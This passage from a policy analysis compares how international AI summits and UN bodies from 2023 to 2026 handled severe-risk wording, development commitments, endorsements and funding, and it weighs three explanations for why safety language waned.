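| OECD and Hiroshima process | In the Hiroshima code, not the OECD Principles | Company reporting, incident monitor | 46 countries and the EU in GPAI, with the US, without China | Voluntary reports; no money |
| Paris, 2025 | None | None | 58 countries on the Canadian list, with China, without the US or Britain | $400 million for Current AI, without conditions |
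| Nuclear command resolution, 2025 | "Serious and catastrophic outcomes" | None | 118 for, 9 against; US against, China abstaining | A non-binding demand |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025–26 | None in the mandate | Scientific panel of 40 | 117 for the panel's members, with China; US against | No new money, no duties |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Collection of testing tools | 90 states, with both powers | 13 companies promise usage data and language tests |
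| Chinese and American capacity offers, 2026 | None | None that tests models | 38 in WAICO, 35 in the American partnership | Training and investment, without safety conditions |
| Security Council and US–China deal, 2026 | In speeches only | None | 15 Council members; two governments in the deal | Cooperation on incidents |

Four of these texts refer to severe harm: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Hiroshima code and the nuclear resolution. None of the four includes a promise of money for developing countries. The two sums in the last column, from the Bletchley and Paris summits, came without safety conditions.

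No case produced an agreement that names severe risks, includes both the United States and China, and imposes a duty. Bletchley came closest, but China had no part in the testing agreement. Zeng and colleagues describe the summits' outcomes as voluntary, and the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* lists the Council of Europe's convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. China's agreement on WAICO would be binding, but it would commit members only to an organisation that doesn't test models.

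### Counting words in the texts

The simplest evidence for comparing forums is a word count. Singh and colleagues found 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration and none in the New Delhi text. *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, compares the same two texts and notes that the word "risk" has also disappeared.

The trend is real, but the counts barely reflect the largest change in substance, which came at Seoul. The leaders there dropped the warning of severe harm, and their ministers then described the danger more specifically than ever.

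Singh and colleagues also counted only one of the two frames. Showing that development pushed safety out would require counts of both, with development terms rising as safety terms fell. Between Paris and New Delhi, however, the development terms "inclusive" and "sustainable" declined along with "safe".

Natorski analyzed the arguments in the texts rather than counting words. He used public documents from the UN, the OECD, the G7, NATO and other bodies, and attended meetings until mid-2025. He found that governments everywhere describe AI through pairs of opposites: opportunity and risk, innovation and regulation. His method is interpretive, so another reader might choose other passages. Still, if governments pair hope with danger even in bodies where poor countries have little or no voice, a paragraph on development next to a warning does not prove there was a bargain.

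Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's *Framing AI at the UN* (2026) is the most systematic of these studies, though it covers only one government. They marked each passage by theme in 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, and recorded which themes occurred together. AI appeared in 322 of about 8,450 marked passages. It appeared alongside development 165 times, governance 121 times and security 54 times.

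The brief's figure of 40 per cent for development is a share of all pairings, and one passage can produce several. If each passage counts once, about half of the passages on AI also concerned development and about a sixth concerned security. "Security" here includes cybersecurity and data protection, so that share overstates attention to catastrophic risk. The brief's description of its method does not mention a second coder to check the first. Its main conclusion, that China's vagueness is deliberate, goes beyond what co-occurring themes can show. Still, the numbers fit the Chinese government's practice of addressing loss of control at home and talking mostly about development at the UN.

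### Counting speeches

Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, said when he closed the 2026 General Debate, the annual session of speeches by national leaders, that the number of speeches on AI had risen in four years from five to 128 of 194. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), he said this was more than had spoken on climate change and human rights.

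Rahman did not explain the counting method. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) provides an intermediate figure. Its experts and an AI system found mentions of AI in 39 speeches in 2023, the first debate after the launch of ChatGPT. The series of 5, 39 and 128 is plausible, but it combines counts by different people using different methods. Vocabulary also partly explains the low starting figure. In 2022, 91 countries and the EU spoke about digital subjects of some kind, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 77 in brief*. Its examples on AI are the Philippines, which wanted rules against turning AI into a weapon, and Rwanda, which saw uses for it in peace-building.

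A mention can also be very short. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a standard collection of these speeches, gives an average of 123 sentences per speech between 1970 and 2014. One sentence on AI would be less than 1 per cent of a speech that long. In 2023, Digital Watch found that all digital subjects together took up 2.51 per cent of the words.

The more serious problem is that a tally of mentions counts opposite opinions together. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a compilation posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces passages on AI from the 2023 speeches. Its compiler read them as surprisingly strong support for taking AI risk seriously, but they range from Israel's and Britain's calls for serious global action to Malta's dismissive remarks.

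The range of views was at least as wide in 2026. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a handful of companies of running a race "with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN's scientific panel. Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried mostly about unequal benefits. Each of these speeches counts once toward the 128. That figure is good evidence that no government can now ignore AI, but almost no evidence of which frame is winning.

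Even so, the change in rank is striking. In 2023, a UN team used AI to analyse the speeches of 178 leaders and ministers and found that their top concerns were climate, development and peace (UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023)).

### Who signs

Lists of endorsers are weaker evidence than they look because hosts decide whom to ask. Much of the growth from 28 endorsers at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi came from hosts inviting more countries. Nearly every government that attended Bletchley endorsed its declaration, while more than 100 countries took part in Paris and about 60 endorsed the statement. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* compares the four summits in a table that makes the Paris agreement look larger than New Delhi's, because its participants column counts everyone present for Paris but only endorsers for New Delhi.

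The two leading powers, the United States and China, do not follow a simple pattern either. The United States withheld its endorsement only in Paris, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China withheld its endorsement at Seoul, the only time it did so. Both accepted the text with the clearest warning of catastrophe and the text with no warning at all. So neither severe-risk wording nor the strength of the wording on development predicts by itself whether they sign.

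Recorded votes are better evidence because they show refusals and abstentions. The General Assembly has held very few on AI, and the most relevant one, on nuclear command, concerned a duty that applied to nine governments. Sponsorship falls somewhere between the two. It shows active support, but a government that wants good relations with both powers can sponsor both of their drafts, as many did in 2024.

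### Three explanations

Three explanations could account for the pattern in the table. The first is that tying safety to development diluted it. If so, warnings should weaken where development wording gets stronger, and some developing country should have asked for the change. The second is that including development secured signatures and institutions that safety alone could not have. If so, poorer countries should join when the text offers them something and stay away otherwise. The third is that American policy and commercial rivalry mainly caused the pattern. If so, warnings should come and go with the aims of the host and the administration in Washington, whatever the G77 wanted.

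Separating these is difficult because the host, the year, the guest list and the American position usually changed together.

#### Seoul against Paris

The Seoul and Paris summits both produced wording on inclusion, and the ministers at Seoul combined it with the most detailed description of severe risk up to that point. Development language alone therefore cannot have been enough to remove the warning in Paris. The first explanation would need another difference between the summits, and the most obvious is what the French government wanted from its summit.

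*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, supports the third explanation. It attributes the shift from safety to "action" to technological, commercial and political forces, with the addition of innovation at Seoul as an early sign and the new American administration as the prime example. The commercial part of this is convincing. The American part has a timing problem, because the French organisers were already defending their new title four months before the election. The study also claims that the American stance won international support in Paris, which is hard to reconcile with some 60 governments endorsing a text that the United States refused.

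*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), written before the event, noted that France was emphasising access and benefit-sharing, yet it still presented the summits as the natural place for governments to agree on risk thresholds. An informed observer could expect both at once, since access didn't require anyone to abandon the thresholds.

This comparison does not control for the election, the alarm over DeepSeek, or the guest list, which grew several times over. Velasco and colleagues also wrote before the Paris summit that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later hosts might lack. A French government with the same commercial hopes but a stronger safety institute might have kept a paragraph on severe risk.

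#### Paris against New Delhi

The same American administration refused the first of these texts and endorsed the second, so a change of government cannot explain the shift. The text itself had changed, with vaguer wording on development, while severe-risk wording was already absent from the first version. The number of endorsers rose by about half.

That result goes against the first explanation, which implies that one cause should gain what the other loses. It also fits poorly with the second. More than twice as many G77 members endorsed the New Delhi text as the Paris one, although the New Delhi text offered them less. Some may have endorsed it because a developing country hosted the summit, and others because it contained nothing to object to.

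Defenders of the later summits make a subtler version of the second argument. A Carnegie Endowment commentary argues that New Delhi's attention to crop yields, public services and jobs is a necessary part of a safety agenda that the rest of the world can join, and does not dilute it. eTrade for all similarly defended the Paris summit as a rebalancing of risks that critics had mistaken for failure. Both may be right, but that depends on whether governments that joined for development later accept a text on severe risk, and no summit has yet offered them one.

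The third explanation fits best, since the words that disappeared were ones the American government disliked. It also fits commercial interest, because a declaration about wider adoption suits the export message that Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes. But the contrast does not show who removed the words, and it does not control for India's own wish for American investment and many signatures.

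#### The General Assembly against the Security Council

The Assembly's two 2024 resolutions on AI did not mention catastrophe. In September 2026 the Council, where the G77 has no majority, devoted a meeting to the subject. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These specific requests are closer to the programme of the frontier-risk frame than anything in the Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI.

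Severe risk fared better in the Council, which has no development majority, but two facts count against treating this as support for the first explanation. The Council has adopted nothing on AI, and the Assembly, with all its developing countries, adopted a warning of "catastrophic outcomes" when Mexico proposed one for nuclear command. The Assembly's majority accepts such language when a sponsor proposes it and the burden falls on others.

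The contrast also does not account for two years of events, especially the break-in at Hugging Face, or for the difference between speeches and a negotiated text. Comparing the two chambers in the same week removes the effect of those two years and narrows the gap. The UN's summary of the 2026 General Debate, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, describes "control, accountability and equitable access looming large" in the Assembly too.

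### How well each explanation holds up

The first explanation, dilution, has the least support if it means that governments traded warnings for clauses on capacity. There is no evidence in any of the cases that a developing country asked for a warning to be removed, or that a government gave one up to get such a clause.

When sponsors focus on development, severe risks tend to drop out of the text unless someone insists on including them, even if nobody has bargained them away. *AI Safety* (2024) compares the Bletchley Declaration with the one that GPAI ministers adopted in New Delhi six weeks later, and finds the later one more favourable to innovation, with an implied willingness to compromise on safety. This is a judgement of tone, not a measurement. American policy after January 2025 cannot explain every omission, because the Biden administration was in office at the time of the New Delhi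 declaration and led a General Assembly resolution the following March that did not repeat the Bletchley warning. Safety advocates can help prevent such omissions by proposing a paragraph early, which is much easier than undoing a bargain.

The second explanation accounts for institutions better than for signatures. The UN panel has a safety component, led by Bengio, that its mandate did not guarantee, and its members took office over American opposition with the votes of developing countries. The Assembly probably would not have created a panel on frontier risk alone, without regional seats or provisions on capacity in the same resolution. Nobody proposed such a panel, though, so this cannot be tested. At Bletchley, safety on its own was enough to start an international scientific report, but with far fewer countries behind it.

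This gain is also the least secure. Oweke expects governments to review the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028. They could deepen the UN's mandate on AI, and even start work on a legal instrument, or they could decide that the panel and the Dialogue are ineffective and close them.

The third explanation accounts for most of what safety advocates lost at the summits, provided that its two parts, commercial rivalry and American policy, are treated separately. Commercial rivalry came first and shaped the French and Indian agendas. American policy then mattered in Paris and probably in New Delhi, and it directly explains the vote against the UN panel.

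But none of the three explains what happened in the autumn of 2026. The same American administration was in office, the rivalry with China had intensified, and development was as prominent as ever. Yet the Council took up loss of control, France returned to a subject it had played down, and the United States and China agreed to cooperate on incidents. The most likely cause is the series of incidents. Safety advocates gained more from a few months of visible failures than from any choice of allies, though the UN panel was there to describe those failures to every member state.

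### Whether capacity-building advocates gained money or only wording

They gained a lot of wording, some seats and little money. In the Assembly, they won their own resolution and a detailed topic in the Global Dialogue. They also won regional balance on the panel and an equal say in GPAI for the few developing countries that belong to it.

The £80 million announced at Bletchley and the $400 million for Current AI bring the funding in the table to about $500 million, part of it from philanthropies and companies. The smallest fund António Guterres proposed in 2025 was twice as large, and governments have not created it. In September 2026 Jahangir and Hendrix still described a capacity-building fund as "proposed". That month Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh asked the Assembly for technology transfer, skills and affordable access, much the same list the Assembly had endorsed two years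 before.

Safety advocates obtained less money than capacity-building advocates, but it covered a much larger share of what they needed. The budgets that Britain, Canada and Australia first announced for their safety institutes total less than $200 million. A few hundred specialists can test most of the models that matter for catastrophic risk, whereas $500 million for capacity building, divided among more than 130 countries, comes to less than $4 million each.

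Training has arrived more reliably than any other form of capacity, and a workshop costs far less than a data centre. Chinese diplomats told the UN that a workshop in Shanghai, held with the UN Secretariat within two months of China's resolution, drew representatives from nearly 40 countries. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote this claim as part of China's effort to present itself as a responsible power. The claim does serve that effort, but the workshop also took place. In July 2026 the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva Dialogue that most of these countries still lacked the means to build, govern and benefit from AI. It warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that they could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

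Association with safety does not seem to have hurt advocates of capacity building, since the United States objected in Paris to the language of inclusion itself. The largest sums announced at the summits were commercial investments in France and India, which were not committed to either safety or capacity building.

Some recent offers would serve both development and safety. President Emmanuel Macron told the Assembly in 2026 that every region should have its own computing power and models, and "the capacity to audit these models" independently. Lee proposed a global AI hub that would bring in the multilateral development banks. Neither president named a sum in the speeches as Xinhua reported them.

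Neither side can easily check whether earlier promises were kept. Oweke calls the implementation of the summits' agreements "uneven and unclear at best". The non-profit Partnership on AI plans to track the status of the safety and access commitments made at all four summits (Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*).
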